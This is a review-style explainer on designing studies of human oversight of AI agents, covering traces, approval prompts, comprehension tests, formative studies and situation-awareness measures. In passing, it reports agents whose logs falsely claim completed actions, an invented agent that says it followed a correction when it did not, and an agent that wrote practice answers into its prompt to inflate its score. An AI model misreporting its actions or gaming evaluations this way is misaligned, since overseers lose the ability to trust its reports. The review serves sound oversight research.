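# Evaluating whether human oversight of AI agents improves users' understanding, confidence and control: study designs and their pitfalls

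## What does a study of agent oversight have to tell apart?

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by acting on software, websites or files, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The agent takes a goal in plain language, uses a language model to turn it into a plan, and carries out the plan through tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a connected account. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) call the difference between what the user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. An agent can misread the goal, plan badly for a goal it read correctly, or go wrong while carrying out a sound plan.

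Human oversight exists to catch and repair such failures. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence what the system does or the effects of its actions. That person needs some view of the agent's work, and most agent products provide a trace, which is a record of the agent's plan, reasoning and actions, often with screenshots. Designers who add a clearer trace, an editable plan or a pause button usually claim that it helps people understand and control the agent. To test that claim, a study has to distinguish between several things that people often treat as one in everyday speech, such as knowing what the agent did, feeling sure about it and being able to change it.

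### The usual forms of oversight

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that works in a web browser. The interface combines the usual forms of oversight. Before the agent starts, the user can read and edit its step-by-step plan. While it runs, the user can watch the browser and take it over. The agent stops and asks for approval before an irreversible action. At the end, it presents an answer and a summary of the process, and the user can check both.

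Reviewing a plan takes little effort because the agent hasn't done anything yet, but the user can't catch mistakes the agent will make later, while carrying it out. Approving individual actions brings the check closer to the moment of harm, but it can become a habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company made automatic checking the default on several of its plans, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Researchers can't infer carelessness from an approval rate without knowing how many of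 the approved actions were wrong.

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer single steps and interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on Anthropic's usage data. Counts of interruptions cannot show whether users interrupt at the right moments, so a study also has to assess that separately.

Checking the finished result is the most familiar form of oversight, but Passi and Singh give two reasons why it can fall short. The first is the volume of messages agents can produce. A team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The second is that bad work can produce a good result. In a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent had to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used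 one fly's speed for the whole group, and the answer passed because that fly happened to walk at about the average speed.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same difficulty in chemical plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it failed. She noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log helped little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The skills needed to take over also fade without use, and she concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested what happens to people who have fallen "out of the loop". They automated a navigation task with an expert system,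 a program that gives advice in a specialised field, and then had it fail. People with a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much control people had kept mattered a good deal, and Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mostly to a shift from active to passive processing of information. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's firm, distinguish detecting that a system has failed from understanding what state it is in, and studies of agents need to make the same distinction.

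### The chain from display to result

Anyone who claims that an interface improves oversight assumes a chain of seven steps. The interface shows the relevant fact. The user notices it, understands it, judges it correctly and intervenes. The agent complies, and the result improves.

Take an invented case. A shopper has ordered the same lamp twice. Order 4417 will go to her new flat, and order 4423 will go, by mistake, to her old one. She asks an agent to cancel the duplicate, meaning 4423, and the agent cancels 4417. The shop lets customers ask for a cancelled order back within the hour, so she still has time to put things right. Her oversight can fail at any of the seven links:

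1. The interface does not show the fact. The trace reads "Duplicate order cancelled" and gives no order number, so however carefully she reads it she cannot find the mistake.
2. She does not notice it. The order number stands forty lines down in a log, and she reads the last line.
3. She does not understand it. She reads "4417 cancelled" but thinks that 4417 was the order for the old flat.
4. She misjudges it. She knows that the agent cancelled the order for the new flat, but it compared the two orders step by step, and she supposes that it had a reason.
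5. She does not intervene. She knows that the agent made a mistake, believes that cancellations are final, and closes the window.
6. The agent does not comply. She tells it to restore 4417 and cancel 4423. It replies that it has done so, and it has done neither.
7. The result does not improve. The agent cancels 4423 and then asks for 4417 back, but another customer has bought the last lamp. Had she done nothing, one lamp would at least have reached her old address.

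Existing accounts of oversight list similar requirements. For Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer needs knowledge of the situation, the power to make a difference, self-control (which includes the ability to stay attentive) and the right intentions. They use "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to influence the system, such as a broken stop button, which is a failure at the sixth link in the chain. Passi and Singh list knowledge, observation, control and intervention, and they also criticize current products. The builders they observed put most of their effort into ways of intervening, because a confirmation prompt is easier to make than a usable account of what an agent has done. Such products provide the fifth link in the chain but little of the first three.

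Studies of real users show failures at specific links in the chain. One participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added two side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log recorded three items going into the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser had gained only two. This is a failure at the first link, and it is worse than showing nothing because the display gave false information. In their second study, several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable, which is the same error as the shopper's at link four.

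Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, counted the losses stage by stage. They had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code contained a seeded error, a mistake that the researchers had placed there, and the automatic checks on the screen did not catch it. This gave 71 usable cases:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
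|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked a risk that the task's requirements raised | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors by other routes, for a total of 28. These stages do not correspond exactly to the seven links, because the programmers had to run code to produce evidence of the error, while the shopper only has to find it in a trace. Nearly everyone checked something, but the largest loss came at the next stage, checking something relevant. In five cases the participant had evidence of the error on the screen and did not recognise it, and in four more the participant recognised the error but failed to repair it. Recording only whether people checked would have put oversight at 92%, while recording only repairs would have put it at 39% without showing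 at which stage the other cases failed.

### Six measures

Researchers use six measures along this chain, and some of them do not measure a link at all.

| Measure | Definition | Link | What a researcher would record in the lamp case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What a person can correctly say or predict about the agent's plan, actions and results, as shown by a test | Noticing and understanding (2, 3) | Her answer to "Which order did the agent cancel, and where was it going?" |
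| Oversight quality | How well a person tells acceptable agent behaviour from unacceptable behaviour and gets the latter put right, at what cost | Judging and intervening (4, 5), and the repair that follows | Whether she rejects the wrong cancellation, accepts a correct one and gets the mistake repaired, and how long she takes |
| Confidence | How sure a person says they are of their own verdict on the agent's work | None; it is a belief about link 4 | Her rating of how sure she is that her verdict is right |
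| Perceived control | How far a person feels able to direct the agent | None; it is a belief about links 5 and 6 | Her rating of "I could make the agent do what I wanted" |
| Effective control | How far a person's interventions change the agent's behaviour and results in the way intended | Compliance and result (6, 7) | Which orders stand after her correction |
| Preference | Which interface a person says they like or would choose | None | Which of two traces she would pick |

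A researcher can test the first link without participants by comparing the trace with the shop's records. The comparison shows whether the trace contains the order number and whether that number is correct.

The shopper can do well on one measure and badly on a related one. If she correctly reports that the agent cancelled the order for the new flat but lets the cancellation stand, she gets full marks for understanding and none for oversight quality. She might also read "Duplicate order cancelled" and say she is extremely confident in a verdict that is wrong. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied were often just as sure about errors they had missed. If she spots the mistake at once and gives the right instruction but the agent ignores it, her judgement is perfect but she has no effective control.

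A user can feel in control of an agent when she isn't. Suppose she presses "stop" and the button turns grey, but the agent has already sent the cancellation. She may well still feel in charge, and researchers can test for this with placebo controls, which look live but do nothing. Conversely, a user who doubts that the agent will respond to her may type one correction that fixes everything. A user might also like the one-line trace best because it is short, and so choose a screen that could never have shown her the mistake.

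Trust is a belief about the agent, while confidence is a belief about one's own verdict, so a user who deeply distrusts an agent can be very confident that it has made a mistake. The list excludes activity, such as inspecting the code, running extra tests and questioning the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues call these visible actions, by which a person seeks or weighs evidence about the agent's work, behavioural oversight. They distinguish it from effective oversight, which means that the person found and fixed the seeded error.

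### How the studies are built

Suppose researchers want to compare the one-line trace with a trace that gives the order number and the address. Each person uses one trace in a between-participant design and both in a within-participant design. The within-participant design needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves, which accounts for differences in how carefully people read. Its weakness is carry-over, since someone who has just caught a wrong cancellation with the first trace will be looking for another with the second.

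Counterbalancing deals with this by having half of the participants start with the old trace and half with the new one, and by rotating the tasks as well. Participants still improve with practice, but this helps both conditions about equally. Dissanayake and colleagues counterbalanced their tasks and showed participants their results after the first round. Participants repaired 10 of 36 seeded errors before seeing their results and 18 of 35 afterward.

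Researchers mostly measure confidence, perceived control and preference with rating scales. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate their confidence from 1 ("Not at all confident") to 7 ("Extremely confident"). Two people who both answer 5 may not be equally confident. In the Python study, when people rated themselves more thorough than usual, they had spent longer on the task than usual, but people who generally gave high ratings were not more thorough than anyone else.

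An effect size states how large a difference is in relation to the spread of the data. The common version, Cohen's *d*, is

*d* = (mean with the new interface − mean with the old one) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual scores scatter around their mean. If people take 60 seconds on average to check the cancellation with the old trace and 50 with the new one, and the standard deviation is 20 seconds, then *d* is −0.5. Hedges' *g* is the same figure with a small correction, because small samples exaggerate *d*. By convention 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

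A 95% confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, calculated so that if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. "Confidence" here does not refer to how sure the participants feel. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people gave the right verdict 72.9% of the time with the old trace and 77.1% with a new one. Hedges' *g* was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with a medium-sized harm, no effect or a large benefit.

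That study also used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which people produce by hand what the finished system would produce automatically. The agent's runs were real, but the researchers wrote the new interface's highlights and checklists themselves. They followed the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed it as met. This method can test how people respond to a design before anyone has built it, but it doesn't show whether software could generate the same highlights and checklists.

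## What can a formative study show, and what can it not?

A formative study is an early, usually qualitative study that identifies users' problems and needs before designers settle on a design. Researchers have a small number of people use an existing product, or ask them about products they already use, and look for where things go wrong. Papers on agent oversight often begin with such a study and then present an interface meant to fix the problems found. The study can't show that the new interface works, because the interface didn't exist when the study was done.

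### From a session to a design goal

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (*HierarchiCraft*, 2025) ran a formative study with ten people before building an agent that plans with explicit symbolic rules. In sessions of about 45 minutes, participants worked through five tasks: planning a trip, shopping online, processing documents, editing images and playing a game. The researchers randomly assigned the tasks to three existing agents, chosen because each displays its work differently. One shows every action as a clickable node with a screenshot, one embeds the actions in a replay of the screen, and one offers only the replay.

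The problems a study can find depend on who takes part. The HierarchiCraft paper doesn't report who its ten participants were. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited twelve employees of a large technology firm for their first study of Magentic-UI. All of them were already familiar with agents, though none had used this one, so the study was unlikely to reveal difficulties that only complete beginners have.

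In a think-aloud session, participants say what is going through their minds as they work. The HierarchiCraft participants had to say whether they thought the agent's work was correct and how they spotted errors, so the researchers could learn why participants clicked something as well as what they clicked. A semi-structured interview usually follows, in which the researcher has a list of topics but can pursue whatever comes up.

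The researchers then use thematic analysis to turn hours of talk into a few findings. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The coders first go through all the material to become familiar with it. They label the passages that matter with short codes, group the codes into themes, merge or split themes that overlap, name them, and work out how the themes relate. Coding is inductive when the codes come from the material and deductive when they come from questions the researchers had beforehand. Many studies mix the two. Faas and colleagues used a "reflexive" version, in which coders use their own knowledge to interpret the material, so another team might group the same remarks differently without having made a mistake.

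The last step goes from theme to design goal. In the HierarchiCraft study it looked like this:

| What happened in the sessions | Theme | Design goal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log claimed that all four chosen items were in the shopping cart, which held two | Interpretable planning and action | Plans that people can follow and that match the real state of the website |
| A participant wanted a hotel for July 4–12 and the agent chose July 9–12; after a correction it chose July 4–August 12 | Reliable control | An agent that absorbs feedback and signals that it has understood |
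| Participants lost their place in long lists of steps and wanted to pause the agent | Flexible error detection and correction | Plans at several levels of detail, with pausing and more than one way to correct |

The left-hand column lists observations and the right-hand column lists decisions. The cart shows that an agent's log can be false, and one participant said they would probably have believed it until the groceries arrived. A designer could respond by putting a picture of the cart beside the claim, having a second program count the items, or waiting for a better agent. Zhou and colleagues concluded that agents need "symbolic checking mechanisms", which their own system provides. None of the participants they quote had asked for these. The hotel dates show that a correction can fail, the sixth link in the chain from display to result. They don't show that storing corrections as symbolic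 rules would make the next one succeed. According to the paper's abstract, the formative study and a comparative evaluation show that HierarchiCraft improves understanding, oversight and confidence. The formative study cannot support any part of that claim, because its participants used other agents.

### Watching people and asking them

A formative study's findings depend heavily on whether the researchers watch people work or ask them about it afterwards. In the first Magentic-UI study, the researchers did both. Each participant had an hour to run three set tasks at the same time, as a busy user might, and then one of their own. The set tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart, save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to an alphabetised file, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

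Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked every result by hand. They found wrong results in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault. These figures depend on what the researchers counted as wrong. Only one recipe attempt produced exactly the right list. Three gave a reasonable but incomplete answer by an unexpected route, and in another the participant noticed an error and thought it acceptable. Some participants also changed their goal during the task, and the researchers scored them against the new one.

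In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The price also depended on whether the family lived in Washington State, and the agent assumed that they didn't. Two people caught this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be looking at the screen. An interviewer who relied on the participants' own accounts would have heard about the estimated price from three people and missed the other three cases.

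Dissanayake and colleagues relied on such accounts in the interviews that preceded their Python experiment. They spoke to twelve regular users of generative AI (four undergraduates, four graduate students and four working professionals). They asked each one to recall times when they had accepted or acted on AI output without evaluating it carefully. They then asked what had led to the lapse, whether the person had noticed it at the time, and what had changed in their attention or posture. They coded the answers mostly deductively, using categories from the interview guide.

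Participants said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and when the AI had done well so far. Several described staying busy without evaluating anything, for instance by sending the agent one short instruction after another to fix whatever had failed. Some were more aware of this than others. One participant knew they were doing it and called it a problem of discipline. Another said they might not notice when they were really busy. A third noticed only after an AI cited an article that did not exist, and then started verifying things again. According to the paper's abstract, users "only recognized these lapses in retrospect", but this overstates the interview evidence, since some of the participants had skimped on purpose.

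People can only recall lapses that they noticed, and several of these participants noticed theirs because the output had visibly gone wrong. If someone approved a faulty spreadsheet and nobody ever found the fault, that lapse can't come up in an interview. Recalled lapses therefore probably lean towards those that ended in an obvious failure, and more interviews would not correct for that.

Interviews of this kind are good for deciding what to measure, and Dissanayake and colleagues used theirs that way. They chose programming because researchers can test whether code is correct. Interviewees often judged an output by whether it ran, so the experiment included some errors that the automatic checks revealed and some that they did not. The story of the invented article suggested that a visible failure prompts people to start checking, so participants worked through several tasks in a row to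 let the researchers see whether the effect lasted. The researchers recorded several kinds of data because no single sign of inattention was reliable; a short prompt, for example, can come from a careless user or an efficient one.

### What the set-up does to the behaviour

Participants in a formative study behave partly as they normally would and partly as the researchers have told them to. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examined how often an agent should stop to ask for confirmation. Eight people each completed five tasks in a 45-minute session, for a total of 40 trials. In the first task they had to check every step, and in the other four they confirmed the result only at the end. The researchers then interviewed them about how often they would like to confirm.

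Seven of the eight participants disliked confirming only at the end. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take over the agent's screen. The researchers also found a recurring sequence they call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. Participants compared the final screenshot with what they had wanted. If it looked wrong, they went through the history from the beginning until they found the faulty step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Confirmation occurred in all 40 trials, diagnosis in 35 and correction in 33.

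We can learn little from the first of these counts, because participants confirmed when the procedure required it. Their dislike of late confirmation is also hard to interpret, because everyone checked step by step first, while still learning, and then confirmed late in four consecutive tasks. The way they searched is more informative. The same pattern appeared across different tasks and displays, and two people who knew the game well instead jumped straight to the key moments.

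Thinking aloud may itself change how people check. Participants who have to announce a verdict must first form one, and asking them how they located the error suggests that there is one. At home, the same people might only glance at the result. Talking could also distract them from the screen. Participants in the checkpoint study thought aloud and still failed to identify an existing error in five trials. Two of these were hotel bookings in which it wasn't clear what counted as wrong, and three were in the cooking game Overcooked, where participants saw that something had gone wrong but expected the agent to correct itself. The study had no silent comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have missed more or fewer errors in silence. The HierarchiCraft study and the first Magentic-UI study had no such group either. Thinking aloud doesn't guarantee careful checking. One Magentic-UI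 participant said that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and that they would trust it anyway. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues no longer required thinking aloud in their final study, which compared two interfaces for speed.

Findings can also depend on the particular agent used. In the checkpoint study, only Browser Use could play Overcooked reliably, so difficulties with the game can't be separated from difficulties with Browser Use's display, which showed screenshots without a log. Zhou and colleagues say that the two other agents, Manus and ChatGPT Agent, each handled one everyday task and one office task, but they list the travel and shopping tasks under Manus and the document and image tasks under ChatGPT Agent. If the list is right, any difference between everyday and office work in that study could just as well be due to differences between the two products.

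The HierarchiCraft participants complained that they couldn't see a plan before the agent started, and the paper treats this as a fault of current agents in general. Magentic-UI already showed users an editable plan, yet ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium task still ended wrong. The tasks differ, so this comparison doesn't test whether plans help, but it does show that many errors can remain even when people get the plan they ask for.

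The HierarchiCraft and checkpoint studies may not be separate evidence. They come from the same laboratory at Georgia Tech and share three authors. Both used travel planning, shopping, document processing, image editing and a game, with three agents that had the same three kinds of display, in 45-minute sessions. Both report a hotel booking in which July 4 became July 9. HierarchiCraft had ten participants and the checkpoint study had eight, and only the checkpoint paper mentions the switch from checking every step to checking at the end. Neither the HierarchiCraft paper nor the main text of the checkpoint paper states whether the sessions overlapped. Until this is clarified, it is safer to treat the two as one line of evidence based on at least ten people. If the sessions were the same, they were used to support hierarchical plans in one paper and scheduled checkpoints in the other, which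 would show how strongly the researchers' question shapes the themes.

### From request to approval

Some researchers go further and hold co-design workshops, in which the people who would use a system help the researchers design it. Faas and colleagues held four workshops with three people each, all experienced graders in computer science or psychology, to design an interface for overseeing an AI that marks student tests. The AI only assigned points, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. Each group met twice for two hours. In the first meeting, the participants oversaw the AI, reflected on the experience, and sorted their needs on a shared diagram. In the second, they collected ideas and built a paper model of their ideal interface.

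Because the workshops began with participants doing the work, they revealed a tendency to regrade that a list of requests would probably have missed. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each, but most started by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had sent them back to old habits. Two groups therefore left out the option to accept or reject individual tests, because it invites people to regrade everything.

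Other ideas had little to do with catching errors. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with fellow tutors, and another drew a penguin that danced or smiled when a good answer came up. Faas and colleagues take these as signs that overseers want company and some fun, but they warn that a human-like AI may bias the people who are supposed to check it. They offer their twelve design considerations as points for reflection and call for further studies of their effects.

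Some teams are less cautious with participants' wishes and can easily end up reasoning in a circle. People in a formative study ask for a feature, the designers build it, and similar people then say they like it. Their approval confirms that the wish was widely shared, but it doesn't show that the feature helps anyone oversee an agent.

The Magentic-UI studies came close to this. Five participants in the first study asked for highlights or notes on the screenshots. The researchers added highlights to all three designs in the second study, and several participants were pleased to have them. Eight of the twelve people in the second study had also been in the first. But requests don't reliably predict what people will like. One participant in the first study had suggested a flow diagram of the agent's steps, yet the flowchart was the least popular of the three new designs, and people found the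 fewest errors with it. For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited twelve new people and scored their verdicts, and the share of correct verdicts barely changed.

The checkpoint study is similarly circular. Seven of eight people disliked confirming at the end, so the researchers designed intermediate checkpoints, which 39 of 48 people from a university community then preferred. The researchers also timed the tasks, which gave them a result that didn't depend on opinion. Recruiting new people makes such a study less circular, but they may well share the earlier group's tastes. It matters more to measure something that participants' preferences can't influence, such as how many seeded errors they find.

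### What eight or twelve people are enough for

Samples of this size would be far too small for estimating how often something happens. They are often large enough for finding out that it happens at all. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants will run into it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A problem that affects a quarter of users has a 90% chance of appearing at least once among eight participants, and a 97% chance among twelve. For a problem that affects one user in twenty, the chance is only 46% even with twelve. The calculation assumes that the participants resemble the users in question, that the tasks give the problem a chance to appear, and that the researchers recognise it when it does. A small study is therefore likely to find the common problems and miss many of the rare ones, including some that do serious damage.

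The same sessions can't show how often Magentic-UI fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors so that there would be something to observe. Ten of the twelve attempts at the aquarium task ended wrong, but even if those twelve had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 52% to 98%.

More participants would narrow the interval, but at this stage the money is usually better spent elsewhere. Qualitative work takes a lot of time per person. The grading workshops alone took about 16 hours, and one coder went through all the recordings. Small studies also let researchers change course. A team that learns from twelve people that it has misunderstood the problem can start again at little expense. Dissanayake and colleagues revised their interview guide after the first few conversations, which would be awkward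 in an experiment that has to treat all participants the same way.

A single well-documented case shows that a kind of failure is possible, and a second one from elsewhere makes it less likely that the failure is peculiar to one product. The false cart log in the HierarchiCraft sessions matches the one that misled a participant in the Magentic-UI pizza task, which involved a different agent and research team. Neither study shows how many users would be misled, but together they suggest a precise test. Later researchers could place a false entry in the log, leave the true contents visible in the cart, and count how many people can say what the agent has actually bought.

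## How can a study test whether users understand what an agent is doing?

Being able to say what the agent bought is only one kind of understanding. A user can understand what is written in the trace, what the agent did, and what it would do next or in another situation, but may understand one of these without the others. In another version of the lamp case, the trace reads "Cancelled duplicate order 4423", but the agent cancelled 4417 because it always cancels whichever order came first.

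| What the user may understand | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the trace says | "According to the trace, which order did the agent cancel?" | 4423 |
| What the agent did | "Which order has the shop cancelled?" | 4417 |
| What the agent would do in another case | "If you had placed the order for your old flat first, which order would the agent have cancelled?" | The one for the old flat |

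A shopper who carefully reads only the trace will answer 4423 whether the question is about the trace or the shop, and she will be wrong about the shop. To say what the agent would have done in another case, she has to know the rule it follows, which a single trace is unlikely to reveal. Real agents also vary from run to run, so to score answers to this kind of question, researchers have to run the agent several times in the changed situation and record what it usually does.

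### Looking up the answer

The simplest method is a comprehension test. Researchers take a finished run, write questions about it, decide on the correct answers, and have people answer while using the interface. A high score shows only that people can find those particular facts. A designer can raise the score by displaying the tested facts prominently on the opening screen, which doesn't help anyone who needs to know something else. It is safer if the person who writes the questions hasn't seen the new interface.

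In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) used this method to test an interface for people who run several agents at once. They compared the interface with the Hermes Dashboard, the native display for the open-source Hermes agent. The agent had carried out two research tasks, twice each. In one it trained a model to classify medical images, and in the other it repeatedly rewrote a prompt to get better answers to difficult medical questions. For each of the four runs, the researchers wrote 14 or 15 questions about what the agent had done overall, how long each part took, which files it wrote, which commands it ran, and how to debug the run.

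Eight people each read a run of one task in AgentGUI and a run of the other task in the dashboard, and four of them began with AgentGUI. They had five minutes to explore beforehand, and the quiz told them where to find the relevant information. They took 38% less time per question with AgentGUI, averaging 90 seconds compared with 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. They also rated AgentGUI lower for mental demand, effort and frustration.

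A *p*-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the interface had no effect. Zhao and colleagues calculated it by taking each person's difference between the two interfaces, reversing the signs in all 2^8 = 256 possible ways, and counting how many of the resulting averages were at least as far from zero as the real one. The *p*-value was 0.023 (6 of 256) for time and 0.031 (8 of 256) for accuracy, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. The clearest result was for questions about how long things took, which people answered 59 seconds faster (*p* = 0.008, or 2 of 256). This is the lowest value the test can give with eight people, and it means that all eight were faster with AgentGUI.

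The accuracy result is weaker. One participant got only 50% right with the dashboard, and without that score the dashboard's average would be about 84%. The researchers also removed one question for everyone after finding that it had no correct answer, and they accepted additional answers to two others. Scoring changes like these are hard to avoid, but whoever makes them shouldn't know which interface an answer came from.

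The introduction to the AgentGUI paper claims that the tool helps users understand agent runs 38% faster, but the study section says the quiz measured "trajectory comprehension and information lookup". "Lookup" is more accurate, because the questions told participants where to look and they didn't have to notice anything for themselves. In one of the four runs, the agent had written the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, which the task did not allow. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on new ones. Someone could correctly report which files the agent wrote in that run without realising any of this.

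Fast lookup is still useful because people will probably check less of an agent's work if checking takes as long as the agent took to do it. At the speeds measured, answering all the questions about one run took about 35 minutes with the dashboard and 22 with AgentGUI, while the agent's runs had lasted 19 to 40 minutes.

### Predicting the agent

Prediction questions are harder to answer by looking up the answer. The researcher pauses a run, asks what the agent will do next, and compares the answer with what the agent then does. A high score shows that the person can anticipate this agent at moments like the ones tested. An interface can raise the score by displaying the next step, so that people only have to repeat it. The score can also be high because the next step is obvious, such as submitting a form the agent has just filled in. Researchers can find out how much is obvious by giving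 the same questions to people who know the task but haven't watched the agent.

Counterfactual questions change one detail of the case and ask what the agent would have done. A high score suggests that the person knows which details affect the agent's behaviour, but people can also guess well when the agent does the sensible thing. The test therefore needs cases in which it doesn't, as with the agent that always cancels the first order. A tool that lets users try out changed cases would also raise the score if people could use it during the test.

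Explanations don't necessarily help people predict what a system will do in new cases. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier findings on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier's output. The maps can help people learn which features the classifier is sensitive to, but they didn't make people better at predicting its output for new images.

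Even people who predict an AI system's decisions well may not make good decisions with its help. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable, often had people predict an AI's decision from its explanation. This is a proxy task, an artificial substitute for making a real decision with the AI's help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments and a think-aloud study, which found that results on proxy tasks did not predict results on real decisions. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people decided either.

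This is probably because people who have to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it or let it persuade them. Cau and colleagues gave people an AI's suggestion with different styles of explanation, and had 659 of them identify handwritten digits and 665 judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Inductive explanations, which argue from examples, persuaded people most, even when the AI was wrong. Someone could therefore predict the AI's answer correctly and still adopt it when it is wrong. Both teams studied AI systems that give advice on single decisions, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to agents.

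### Finding the error and freezing the task

Researchers can also give people a run with a known mistake, often one they planted, and ask them to mark the step where it went wrong. A high score shows that people can locate that kind of mistake when they know there is one. An interface that flags suspicious steps can raise the score because people can simply click on the flagged step. To rule this out, researchers can also flag some sound steps and ask people to explain what is wrong with the step they marked.

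People who answer questions after a run may have forgotten what they knew, or may reconstruct it from the outcome. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) avoids this by questioning them during the task. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is about to happen. According to *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, an online description of the method, researchers freeze a simulation at random moments, ask the operator about the situation, and compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. To apply this to the lamp case, researchers would pause the agent, hide the screen, and ask the shopper which order page is open, whether the agent is on course to cancel the right order, and what it will do next.

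A high SAGAT score shows that the person could recall the tested facts without looking them up. An interface can raise the score by repeating those facts so often that people can recite them without knowing what they mean. People can also memorise whatever the researcher asked about last time, so the questions need to vary.

In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) reported two studies in which the interruptions were not intrusive. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon et al. compared the freezing method, in which participants answer questions while the task is paused, with ratings after the trial and with an interview-based method. Only answers given during a freeze correlated significantly with performance on a planning task. The three methods' results did not correlate with one another, which suggests that they measured different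 things.

Pausing an agent is usually easy, but the shop's one-hour limit for restoring an order would keep running. For tasks that can't stop, researchers can ask occasional questions while the work continues. This disturbs people less but leaves room for fewer questions, according to the online guide *Situation awareness*. Someone who lets an agent work in the background and checks the result carefully will get a low SAGAT score but may still catch every mistake. SAGAT is most useful when the user has to be ready to step in at any moment.

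### An agent that announces its actions

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested explanations given during play in a version of the game Overcooked, in which a person and an agent make soup together in a small kitchen. The explanations were messages, given at certain moments, that named the subtask the agent had chosen from a set of twelve, such as fetching an onion. The researchers randomly assigned people to play without messages, to read them at the bottom of the screen, or to hear them in a computer voice. Everyone played four rounds of 80 seconds.

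| Measure | No messages (14 people) | Text (14 people) | Audio (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per round, in points | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Players with messages scored slightly lower and improved faster, but neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.136 and 0.087). Workload ratings did not differ significantly. Of the 13 ratings, only the difference in bond, which was weaker in the audio group, remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

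Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the messages may have helped players adapt to the agent, but these players may just have been catching up after a worse start. If the scores are averages over the four rounds, the trend lines show players with messages about 18 points behind the others in the first round and about 4 behind in the last.

The study cannot show whether the messages improved understanding, because the researchers did not test it. They could have frozen the game and asked players what the agent was about to do. Some players in the text group had hardly seen the messages, and one noticed them only in the last round. Another noticed that in the last two rounds the agent repeatedly announced one action and then did another. The agent chose its subtask again at every time step, so a message could be true when it appeared and outdated a moment later. A player who understood and believed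 an outdated message would have predicted the wrong action. Fernandes and Sardinha think this mismatch weakened the bond in the audio group, because spoken announcements sound like commitments and are hard to ignore. They acknowledge that the quality of the computer voice may also have contributed.

### Rated and tested understanding

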